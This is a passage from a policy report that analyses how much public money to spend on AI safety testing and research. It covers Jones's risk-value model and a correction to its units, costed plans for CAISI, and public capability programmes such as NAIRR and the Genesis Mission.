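| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Testing for deception and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents, which act with little supervision | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
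| Improving test methods | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14–15 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |

The first six areas in the table scored above 4 on both questions, and five of them concern testing or monitoring. Respondents thought the last three mattered but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments are well placed to fund such work because it probably needs more money over a longer period.

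The exact ranking deserves little weight. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and the published list of the fifteen most promising areas includes two whose tractability scores fall below the stated minimum of 4. The scores for detecting hidden abilities and improving test methods are more reliable because more people rated those areas. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields, hoping to receive the money. Still, 52 of the 53 respondents identified at least one area as both important and tractable, which suggests that a modest public programme would have enough plausible projects to fund. The survey can't show that developers would leave those projects undone, although a few respondents named a lack of money for skilled staff as the main obstacle to better tests.

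### The argument from independence

Another argument for public money is that outsiders have reason to doubt a developer's tests of its own model, even if the developer spends the ideal amount on them. The developer chooses the tests, decides when to stop and can leave out embarrassing findings. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers can also have an incentive to understate a model's abilities to satisfy regulators, which gives them a reason to neglect research on hidden abilities.

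The nuclear industry shows how a shared reputation can discourage openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that they abruptly settled after other plant owners pressed them to. Yet the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and has a good record. The institute was backed by federal regulators who could revoke a plant's licence. In one case it forced out a plant owner's senior executives by passing damaging information to those regulators.

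Research funded by a company can still be valuable, particularly if someone outside the company can check the findings and act on them. Public money doesn't guarantee independence, because a university team with a government grant may soften its criticism if the developer can cut off its access to the next model. The terms of access matter about as much as the source of the money, and a credible tester needs the right to publish results that the developer dislikes.

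The government also has its own interests. The United States owns part of Intel, buys AI from several frontier developers for its armed forces, and justifies CAISI's budget partly by the need to outcompete foreign companies. Trout adds that administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as critical to the economy and national security. Officials with those aims might hesitate to publish a finding that would delay an American model but eagerly publish the same finding about a Chinese one. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments may trade off safety against the growth of their own AI industries. Some respondents to the 2025 survey wanted systems for monitoring AI agents to stay outside direct government control, because governments could also use them for surveillance.

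American nuclear policy also offers a precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the licensing to a separate regulator. Congress could separate AI testing from industrial promotion in the same way. CAISI, which does the testing, sits in a department whose main job is to help American business. A government has one reason for candour that a developer lacks, because its own citizens would suffer much of the external harm. That reason is strongest when the officials who publish the test results don't also have to promote the technology.

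## How large a public safety budget should be

Estimates of the right public safety budget differ by a factor of several thousand. A think tank put the cost of the work of CAISI, the federal testing centre, at $84 million a year. A Stanford economist puts the right national figure above $310 billion. Most of the gap comes from the method. The think tank added up the cost of a list of tasks, while the economist asked how much reducing the risk is worth. A third method is to set aside a fixed share of whatever a country or company spends on AI research.

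### What reducing the risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers the chance that AI kills everyone. In his model, a typical person has income y and spends x of it on reducing that chance, which leaves y − x to consume. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth V, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The best x is the one that maximises:

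u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction a person gets from consumption, and each extra dollar adds less of it than the one before. Spending should rise until the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar equals the value of the safety that dollar buys:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × β × V

If s is the share of income that goes on safety, the condition becomes:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

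Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's full model also requires an assumption about how quickly spending reduces the risk. His baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. It also assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the figure to 29.5%.

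Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, drawing the risk from a range of 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

### Reworking the model

Jones's baseline result looks too high on his own figures. In August 2025 he summarised the baseline as spending a year's GDP to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The reduction therefore costs more than three times its value, yet the optimal spending in his model is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

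The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption. Dividing the value of life by ten puts both in the same units. The table compares Jones's published results with results recalculated from his equation after that change. A dash means he gives no figure for that case.

| Assumptions | Published result (% of GDP) | With matching units (% of GDP) |
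|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8 | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3 | 0 |
| 0.1% risk | 0 | 0 |
| 1% risk, less effective research | 7.2 | 0 |
| 5% risk | – | 8.3 |
| 5% risk, less effective research | – | 0 |
| 10% risk | – | 15.8 |

"Less effective research" means that spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%. With matching units, the risk must be ten times as high to produce the same answer, and at baseline effectiveness the model's optimal spending is zero until the risk passes about 2.4%. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably too high as well.

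The zeros are weaker evidence about small budgets than they seem. Jones's curve is based on a guess about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, and it implies that the first $310 billion would reduce the risk only from 1% to about 0.997%. Early spending could easily reduce it by more, because researchers would presumably start with the cheapest and most useful projects.

A simpler test avoids the curve by asking how much a budget would have to reduce the risk to pay for itself. The United States has about 340 million people, so at $10 million each their lives are worth $3,400 trillion:

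reduction needed = budget ÷ (population × value of a life)

| One year's budget | Reduction needed at $10 million a life | Reduction needed at $0.75 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| $84 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 3 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| $310 billion | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 820 |

If the risk is 1 in 100, an $84 million budget pays for itself by removing one part in 400,000 of that risk. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the budget still has to remove only one part in 4,000. The argument for a budget of that size therefore holds despite the mismatch of units, and even if the risk estimate is very wrong. The argument for spending hundreds of billions depends much more on what the money would achieve.

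Jones gave a more cautious figure at the end of his August 2025 talk, when he said $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, was easy to justify. By January 2026 he was again recommending at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026) converts to more than $310 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large spending, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

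### Objections to the inputs

Estimates of the risk come mainly from opinion. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, warns that people handle small probabilities badly and that framing affects their answers. He also quotes critics who think the survey's organisers wrote the questions from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Recommended spending in the corrected model is zero at a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP at 5%, so a modest bias in the survey could decide the result.

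The effectiveness of the spending is even harder to estimate. Jones's main comparison is the Covid-19 pandemic, when people knew that staying at home reduced infections, and the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Lashkari doubts that the right investment is as clear for AI. Climate change may be a closer comparison, and he puts American spending on preventing it at 0.6–1.2%, apparently of GDP. He also notes that many proposals for reducing AI risk would affect AI development, so part of their cost would be lost benefits that don't appear in a research budget.

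Safety spending could even increase the risk from AI. One commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) observes that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Safety methods that also make models more useful are an obvious example. Jones's curve excludes this possibility because his model has risk always falling as spending rises.

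Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that the usual value of a life predicts what a country would pay to prevent extinction. She looks instead at American programmes to find and deflect asteroids. She roughly estimates that they cost $3 billion and halved the risk of a collision that would devastate the country, cutting it by about 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the value she takes from Jones.

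Spending on asteroid defence shows what voters and politicians have accepted, which may be less than they should have spent. Chevalier reports that only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA, so the low spending may reflect how hard it is for the public to judge tiny probabilities. Even at her lower value of a life, spending $84 million would need to reduce the risk by only 1 in 3 million to be worthwhile.

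Her other objection is that one country's spending against extinction protects everyone, so each government has a reason to let others pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and most countries spend almost nothing. This incentive is probably stronger with AI, because a country that leaves safety to others can also earn money from the technology sooner. Protecting American lives alone would still justify a budget in the tens or hundreds of millions, so free-riding mainly weakens the case for the largest sums.

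### What a list of tasks costs

A budget can be set by listing the tasks to be done and costing them, which doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how many people CAISI would need for each job assigned to it by the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It compared these estimates with staffing at similar organisations, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and consulted people who test AI models for a living.

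The estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. Each post therefore costs about $350,000 a year. The institute adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The last four rows below follow from those percentages.

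| Item | Cost ($ million a year) |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings and shaping international standards | 10.2 |
| Leadership and support staff | 12.7 |
| Other overheads | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants | 7.1 |
| Computing | 5.7 |
| Total | 84.0 |

Staff account for about $65 million, enough for roughly 185 posts. The computing budget is small because testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. The institute also priced a $26 million version that would run basic tests on new models but have little capacity to work with industry or other governments. That is close to the $27 million the administration requested for CAISI for 2027, although it wrote the request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how well a model could carry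 out cyberattacks.

A more ambitious plan appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It would cost $67–155 million a year to run, plus $155–275 million to set up. The enlarged centre would also fund research on controlling AI systems and give the president emergency assessments. It would need 80–150 technical staff. At the Institute for Progress's rate they would cost $28–53 million a year, between a third and two fifths of the running costs. The plan divides all the staff by function:

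| Function | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Technical research, including tests | 40–60% |
| Security work, such as simulated attacks | 25–35% |
| Policy and strategy | 10–15% |
| Support, including legal work and managing computers | 15–20% |

The set-up cost is high because of security. Some tests require a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Tests involving nuclear weapons design would also use secret data. The plan therefore calls for a facility that has no connection to outside networks and could withstand attacks by foreign governments. The facility would need only 128–512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its 2024 models. At $2 per chip-hour, running 512 chips all year would cost about $9 million, so security probably accounts for much more of the set-up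 cost than the chips do.

The plan relies on an earlier warning that existing data centres and AI laboratories were not secure enough, and that making them so would take new research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes instead that builders could use proven technology to protect models from the most capable governments. The less sensitive tests could run on the Energy Department's computers. Spreading the set-up cost over five years would bring the plan's total to about $98–210 million a year.

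When a budget is built by costing tasks, an official can check each line and see what work the government would lose by cutting it. But the total depends on who writes the list, and neither plan estimates how much harm its last $10 million would prevent. Both plans also cover only one centre, so they leave out most of the university research and expensive security programmes that a national budget might include. Comparisons with other countries don't settle how large the budget should be either. The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

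### A fixed share of AI research

The best-known proposal for a fixed share comes from *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published in *Science* in May 2024. The article calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. It presents that fraction as comparable to what they spend on making AI more capable, and doesn't derive it from an estimate of the risk.

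Other versions change what the fraction applies to. Western and Chinese scientists who met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 had already asked developers to spend a third on safety, and wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. In 2025 Hinton suggested that companies use about a third of their computing power for safety research. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power but abandoned the promise. A legislature could require such a share by law.

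If the safety budget is set as a fraction of AI spending, its size depends more on which spending is counted than on the fraction. A third of the $728.2 million that the administration requested for AI at NSF and NIST for 2027 would be $243 million, nine times its request for CAISI. A third of SCSP's estimate for all federal AI research would be about $1 billion. A third of Anthropic's computing costs for training, research and internal use would be about $2 billion for the first half of 2026 alone.

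A fixed share is easy to explain, and it lets the safety budget grow with the industry without a new estimate of the risk each year. Gan's model, in which a constant share of computing power for safety performs well under many assumptions, gives it some theoretical support. But a public funder can reach the target by relabelling projects or cutting its other AI research. The rule also works poorly when private companies do most of the capability research, because a government that funded none would have to spend almost nothing on safety, even if companies in its territory were building the world's most dangerous systems. Basing the share on all national AI spending, public and private, would avoid that problem but require a much larger public budget or a levy on developers.

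### Why the answers differ so much

| Basis for the sum | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Minimal CAISI, Institute for Progress | $26 million |
| Full list of tasks, Institute for Progress | $84 million |
| Enlarged centre with set-up costs, Federation of American Scientists | $98–210 million |
| A third of requested NSF and NIST AI money | $243 million |
| A third of all federal AI research | $1 billion |
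| Sum that Jones calls straightforward to justify | $100 billion |
| 1% of GDP, Gilson | $310 billion |

The small sums are what particular work costs, while the large ones depend on what safety is worth, so the two can differ enormously without contradiction. To avoid a fire, a family would pay far more than the few dollars a smoke alarm costs, but it would gain nothing by buying a thousand alarms. Jones's calculation gives a strong reason to fund the tasks on the think tanks' lists and to look for more, but it can't show that hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of useful tasks exist.

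The survey by O'Brien and colleagues gives a rough idea of the number of research areas, and asked about spending $10 million over two years on each. Funding the fifteen most promising areas at that level would cost $75 million a year, and funding all 105 would cost $525 million. Useful spending could go higher, because they identify eight important areas that probably need larger programmes over several years, including protecting the keys that secure a model's weights and working out how models reason internally. Giving each of those eight $100 million a year would still bring the total to only about $1.3 billion.

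### How much money the field could use

The supply of qualified people is probably the tightest limit on spending. At $350,000 a post, $310 billion would pay for nearly 900,000 people, while O'Brien and colleagues found only 515 researchers to invite to their survey. Many more engineers could learn the work, but experienced people would have to take time away from research to train them. If a large budget came before the new staff were trained, much of it would go to higher pay for the same few experts.

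Government has particular trouble hiring AI experts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) found that most of the expertise needed in an AI security crisis lies outside government, and that federal AI teams are typically small and overextended. NIST requires CAISI's employees to be American citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Special hiring rules allow higher salaries for some senior scientists, but hardly enough to match what a frontier developer pays. The $84 million plan includes 185 posts, more than five times the 34 NIST wants to add in 2027.

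Grants avoid some of these limits, but someone has to judge the proposals and check the results. IAPS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* therefore proposes an NSF fellowship that would train young researchers and have them help run a quick grant programme. NSF's expected success rate of 8% suggests that it turns away good projects for lack of money, but the rate covers all sciences, so it doesn't show how many good AI safety proposals NSF rejects.

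A safety program can spend money faster on equipment than on salaries. Even a small team could spend a large budget if it needed to train its own frontier models. Secure facilities are also expensive, but they take time to build. The Federation of American Scientists' plan would begin construction only after a year and reach full capacity after 18 months at the earliest.

These limits favour a budget that grows in steps. If CAISI received $27 million in 2027 and its budget doubled each year, it would pass $84 million in 2029 and $1 billion in 2033. Officials could slow the growth if posts stayed empty or the quality of proposals fell, and speed it up if good projects went unfunded. The secure facility is an exception because it takes so long to build that a government may have to pay for it before its testers are ready.

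## The arguments for and against public money for frontier capability

A government that funds safety research may also want to pay for more capable AI systems. Politicians give four main reasons: military and economic security, independence from foreign suppliers, computing power for academic researchers, and faster science. They often don't distinguish between these aims, but each calls for a different kind of programme, and a sound objection to one may not apply to the others.

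| Aim | Programme that fits it best | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Military and economic security | State-led project | American proposal of 2024 for a new "Manhattan Project" |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | International laboratory, for countries that can't afford their own | Proposals modelled on CERN |
| Computing power for academics | Shared computing | NAIRR |
| Faster science | Shared data, models and computers for scientists | Genesis Mission |

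### A Manhattan Project for AI

The security argument has four premises:

1. The country with the most capable AI will gain a large military and economic advantage.
2. A rival, usually China, could get there first.
3. Private companies alone would be too slow, or would not build what the armed forces need.
4. A government programme could make up the difference.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every intellectual task. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Department would give AI supplies its highest priority rating, so that manufacturers filled those orders first. The original Manhattan Project also relied on contractors,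 but the government owned the plants and was the only customer for the bomb.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. At their third-quarter rate, the four large technology companies spend that much on buildings and equipment in about two weeks. This makes it hard to argue that American companies would be too slow without public money. The argument that they would neglect military needs is more plausible, because they have little commercial reason to train models on classified data or to build data centres that could withstand a determined foreign intelligence service. Those gaps justify contracts for that specific work, but they don't justify a national race to general intelligence.

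Some scholars doubt that the country with the most capable AI system will gain the largest advantage. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the country that best spreads AI through its research and industry will benefit most (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). On this view, a government should spend on skills, infrastructure and links between universities and companies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the Genesis Mission, worries about "strategic surprise", an advance by a rival from which the United States could not recover. Past technologies such as electricity mostly fit Ding's account, because countries gained from them over decades. AI could be different if it greatly speeds up its own development.

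A state project could also provoke the race that its supporters want to win. If the United States announced a crash programme, China would have more reason to match the spending, steal the results or sabotage the data centres, and both governments would have less time to test what they built. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised this objection in a strategy paper in March 2025. The history of the Manhattan Project partly supports it. American leaders began it largely because they feared a German bomb, but continued after their investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. The Soviet Union sped up its programme after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1949.

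Supporters can reply that the race is already under way, so a state project would add little pressure. A single national project might even slow the race, because it could replace several competing American teams with one that would be freer to stop for safety tests. That would happen only if the government took over or merged the existing teams. The commission's plan would have given several competing companies more money and faster equipment deliveries, which would probably have sped them all up.

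### Independence from foreign suppliers

Advocates of national independence in AI expect hospitals, banks and government offices to come to depend on the technology. A foreign company, or the government that regulates it, could then cut off the service or change its terms. They argue that if no domestic company can build an adequate substitute on its own, the government should help pay for one.

The United States has given other countries reason to worry about being cut off. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in January 2025 it announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, which it dropped that May. The argument is much weaker in the United States, where the leading developers are based. American companies do depend on chips made in Taiwan, but that is a reason to build chip factories rather than fund AI research.

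Few other countries could pay for a frontier developer alone, so some researchers have proposed an international laboratory. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments founded in 1954 and fund roughly in proportion to their national incomes. In the simplest version, member countries would pool their money to train models that all of them could use. In a stricter proposal from 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, a treaty would give one laboratory the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. That would deal directly with the danger of a race, but the United States and China would both have to restrain their own developers. Neither version exists, and Britain and the European Union have mostly put their money into computing centres instead.

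CERN's budget is roughly $1.5 billion a year, about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in two weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, that budget would pay for one training run of about 10^27 operations, with nothing left for staff, experiments or serving users. A laboratory with that budget could give its members a dependable model some way behind the frontier, which may be enough for public services.

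Members would find it harder to agree on who controls the finished model than on the budget. A country that joined to gain independence would want its own copy of the weights, so that no other member could cut off its access. But every extra copy makes theft and misuse more likely, and a member could retrain its copy for military use. CERN largely avoids this problem because it can publish its physics results.

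### Computing power for academic researchers

The case for helping academics rests on the claims that some important AI research needs more computing power than universities can buy, that companies won't do that research or won't publish it, and that the government can supply shared computers more cheaply than each university could buy its own.

Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, written for the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and laboratories. They report that the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. They also point out that NSF grants supported Andrew Barto's decades-old work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and that every major AI developer now uses the method. Computing researchers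 would receive much of the money they ask for, so their estimate of its value should be treated with some caution, but reinforcement learning is a strong example. Taufer and colleagues also accept that the government can't and shouldn't try to compete with industry.

NAIRR exists for this purpose. A 2020 law created a task force to design it, and in his 2023 order on AI, President Biden told NSF to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024. NSF kept the pilot running after President Trump revoked the order. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would put NAIRR into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, fears that advanced research will otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

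The NAIRR task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Congress provided $30 million for 2026, about 7% of that annual amount. Companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have contributed computing time, models or software. In August 2025 NSF counted 28 private and non-profit partners and more than 400 research teams. Those figures measure use of NAIRR but don't measure what the research found.

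Suppose NSF spent the whole $30 million on computing at $2 per chip-hour. It would get 15 million chip-hours. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation in Epoch AI's method for costing a training run, that gives:

operations = 15 million × 3,600 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

NAIRR's money would cover about a fifth of a training run of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. At the same prices, that run would cost about $700 million, and NAIRR's money would cover 4% of it. Newer models probably need more computation.

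The same money is much more useful when many teams share it. Divided among 400 teams, it gives each one 37,500 chip-hours, enough to run an eight-chip server for more than six months. A team could use that time to train small models, or to adapt an openly available large model or study how it works internally. NAIRR can therefore be worth funding despite the large gap in spending. To train its own version of Grok 4 every year, NAIRR would need 23 times its present budget, and nearly all of the money would go to one team.

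But cheap computing time can't solve every access problem. Findings from small models don't always hold for the largest ones, and academics still can't examine the leading companies' models without permission. Taufer and colleagues observe that large companies have little incentive to give resources to potential competitors. They also warn against a one-time purchase of chips, because the equipment soon becomes obsolete and researchers need trained staff to help them use it.

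### Faster science and the Genesis Mission

The remaining aim is to use AI to speed up other sciences. Supporters argue that AI can make researchers more productive, that the benefits spill over widely, and that the government owns data and instruments that companies lack. They conclude that public money for combining AI with these data and instruments should produce discoveries that the market would not.

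*The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical PhD student would run in four years. The comparison overstates the robot's ability, because much of a scientist's skill lies in choosing which experiments to run. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better evidence because it solved a problem biologists had worked on for decades. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, which began at Brookhaven, a federal laboratory. Public money paid for the data and a company built the model, so the example supports public spending on data more than on models.

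President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, with the goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, explain that the order can direct the Energy Department to plan and coordinate work but can't create money or new legal powers. The order gave the department 60 days to choose 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show that it could make progress on at least one, according to Scientific American.

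The Energy Department is building a platform that connects scientists with its supercomputers, data, AI models and automated laboratories. A Department of Energy (2026) timeline includes three new machines, one in partnership with AMD and two with Oracle and NVIDIA. By July 2026 the Genesis Mission's list of challenges had grown to 33, ranging from nuclear weapons components to childhood cancer, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal and recommends a much shorter list with measurable targets. One challenge already has such targets, which are to halve the time it takes to develop nuclear reactors and cut their operating costs by more than 50%.

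The Department of Energy chose its first 278 projects in July from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Most are small trials worth $500,000 to $750,000 each. The largest award gives a nuclear energy project $60 million over three years, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). In October the department added 12 large projects worth $159 million in total (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, 2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects. They will cost $434 million, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which repeats a figure from Science News.

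The Genesis Mission has so far produced mostly preparatory work. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported in November that the Energy Department had unveiled its platform and that teams had prepared hundreds of datasets for AI. The small trials last nine months, so most of those chosen in July won't finish until spring 2027. It is too early to say whether the mission makes research more productive.

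Faster biological research could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Sokhansanj and Arnold noted in December 2025 that the White House had not finished several revisions to biosafety rules that it had ordered that May. Federal rules clearly apply to scientists who take federal money, but they may not cover a private scientist who combines a federal model or dataset with experiments in a private laboratory. This is a good reason to test some models before sharing them widely and to keep the most dangerous biological data off the open parts of the platform.

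### How much of the $5 billion is new

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the sum as "Federal commitments" made up of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. It doesn't break down the total or mention a new appropriation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

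Some agencies have announced their own shares:

| Agency | Sum ($ million) | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | over 1,300 | 2027 budget, which Congress had not enacted by 30 November |
| NSF, test sites | over 400 | Not stated |
| Energy Department, research awards | over 250 | The department's own budget |
| Defense Department | over 200 | 2026 budget |
| Interior Department | about 110 | 2025 and 2026 budgets |
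| NSF, datasets | 100 | Not stated |
| NASA | over 100 | Estimate for the next few years |

These sums come to about $2.5 billion, half of the announced total. More than half of the $2.5 billion depends on a budget Congress has not passed yet. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* counts spending from fiscal year 2025, which ended almost two months before the mission began.

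The clearest new money is the $265 million that the 2025 budget law gave the Energy Department for civilian and military AI, equal to about 5% of the White House's $5 billion total. The White House doesn't say whether the total includes this money. If Congress also provided the Defense Department's $1.3 billion on top of its existing research budget, new money could reach about $1.6 billion. Nothing published so far shows that most of the $5 billion is new.

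Money that isn't new can still be useful, depending on where it came from. If an agency gives the Genesis name to a project it was already funding, little changes. For example, the department's $320 million package of December 2025 included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that began in 2001. But if an agency takes money from particle physics to pay for AI, physicists can't do research they would otherwise have done. Adrian Cho reported in *Science* that researchers feared a reorganisation would shrink the department's Office of Science, which funds most of its basic research. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. IFP found that most of the money for the early awards came from the department's regular appropriations, which fits either account.

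Congress has been cautious about adding more money. For 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, which would support Genesis and build supercomputers for it. FedScoop reports that both chambers rejected the request. The Senate committee's November draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three existing offices. For now, the stopgap keeps the department's funding at 2026 levels.

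### Who would have paid otherwise, and who gains

Even if the whole $5 billion were new, it would be less than 1% of the four large technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026. The comparison matters most when the government buys the same things as companies. IFP notes that industry leads in AI models for science, and start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have raised large sums to build automated laboratories. It advises the department to focus on basic science, classified research and problems that need national coordination, such as the electricity grid.

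Two of the October awards show the difference. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will use a detailed computer simulation, or digital twin, of the fusion device it is building. It had already announced work on such a simulation with NVIDIA and Siemens in January 2026, and it needs the device to succeed, so it would probably have done much of this work anyway. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. Researchers everywhere could use the results, so any one company would find it hard to recover the cost. The second award looks like a much better use of public money, though the fusion award could still add something if it makes the company share methods it would have kept private.

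Critics also worry that public programmes will strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. By July, partners had promised Genesis more than $800 million, which the Department of Energy (2026) lists as computing credits, access to models, expertise and direct funding. By November, they had promised $2.5 billion. Google is contributing $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. Credits usually cost a company less than their stated value, and they get scientists used to its products. IFP adds that members of the partnership gain access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure.

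The awards are less concentrated than this suggests. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, federal laboratories lead 87, and companies lead only 19, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. But AIP counts 157 companies among the participants, and universities will spend part of their grants on chips and cloud services from the same few suppliers. The department could limit the advantage by requiring teams to publish the data and models they produce, except dangerous ones, and by ensuring that scientists can move their work between suppliers. NAIRR needs similar terms because its users also depend on donated credits that a company can stop providing.

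## Whether public money adds to private money or displaces it

The fusion company that won a Genesis Mission award would probably have built much of its computer simulation anyway, while the database of RNA structures probably needed the grant to grow. Economists use the term "additionality" for the extent to which public money produces work that would not otherwise have been done. Public money crowds out private money when companies respond by spending less on the same thing, and crowds it in when they spend more.

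Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million on testing its models, and the government gives it a $2 million grant for the tests.

| What the company does | Its own spending ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Added spending per grant dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces $2 million of its own money | 8 | 10 | $0 |
| Replaces $1 million | 9 | 11 | $0.50 |
| Adds the grant to its own budget | 10 | 12 | $1 |
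| Builds a laboratory with the grant, then finds $3 million of further tests worth running | 13 | 15 | $2.50 |

The first two rows show crowding out, and the last shows crowding in. But more spending doesn't always mean more work. If the company adds the grant to its budget and uses it to pay the same testers more, total spending reaches $12 million but the amount of testing stays the same.

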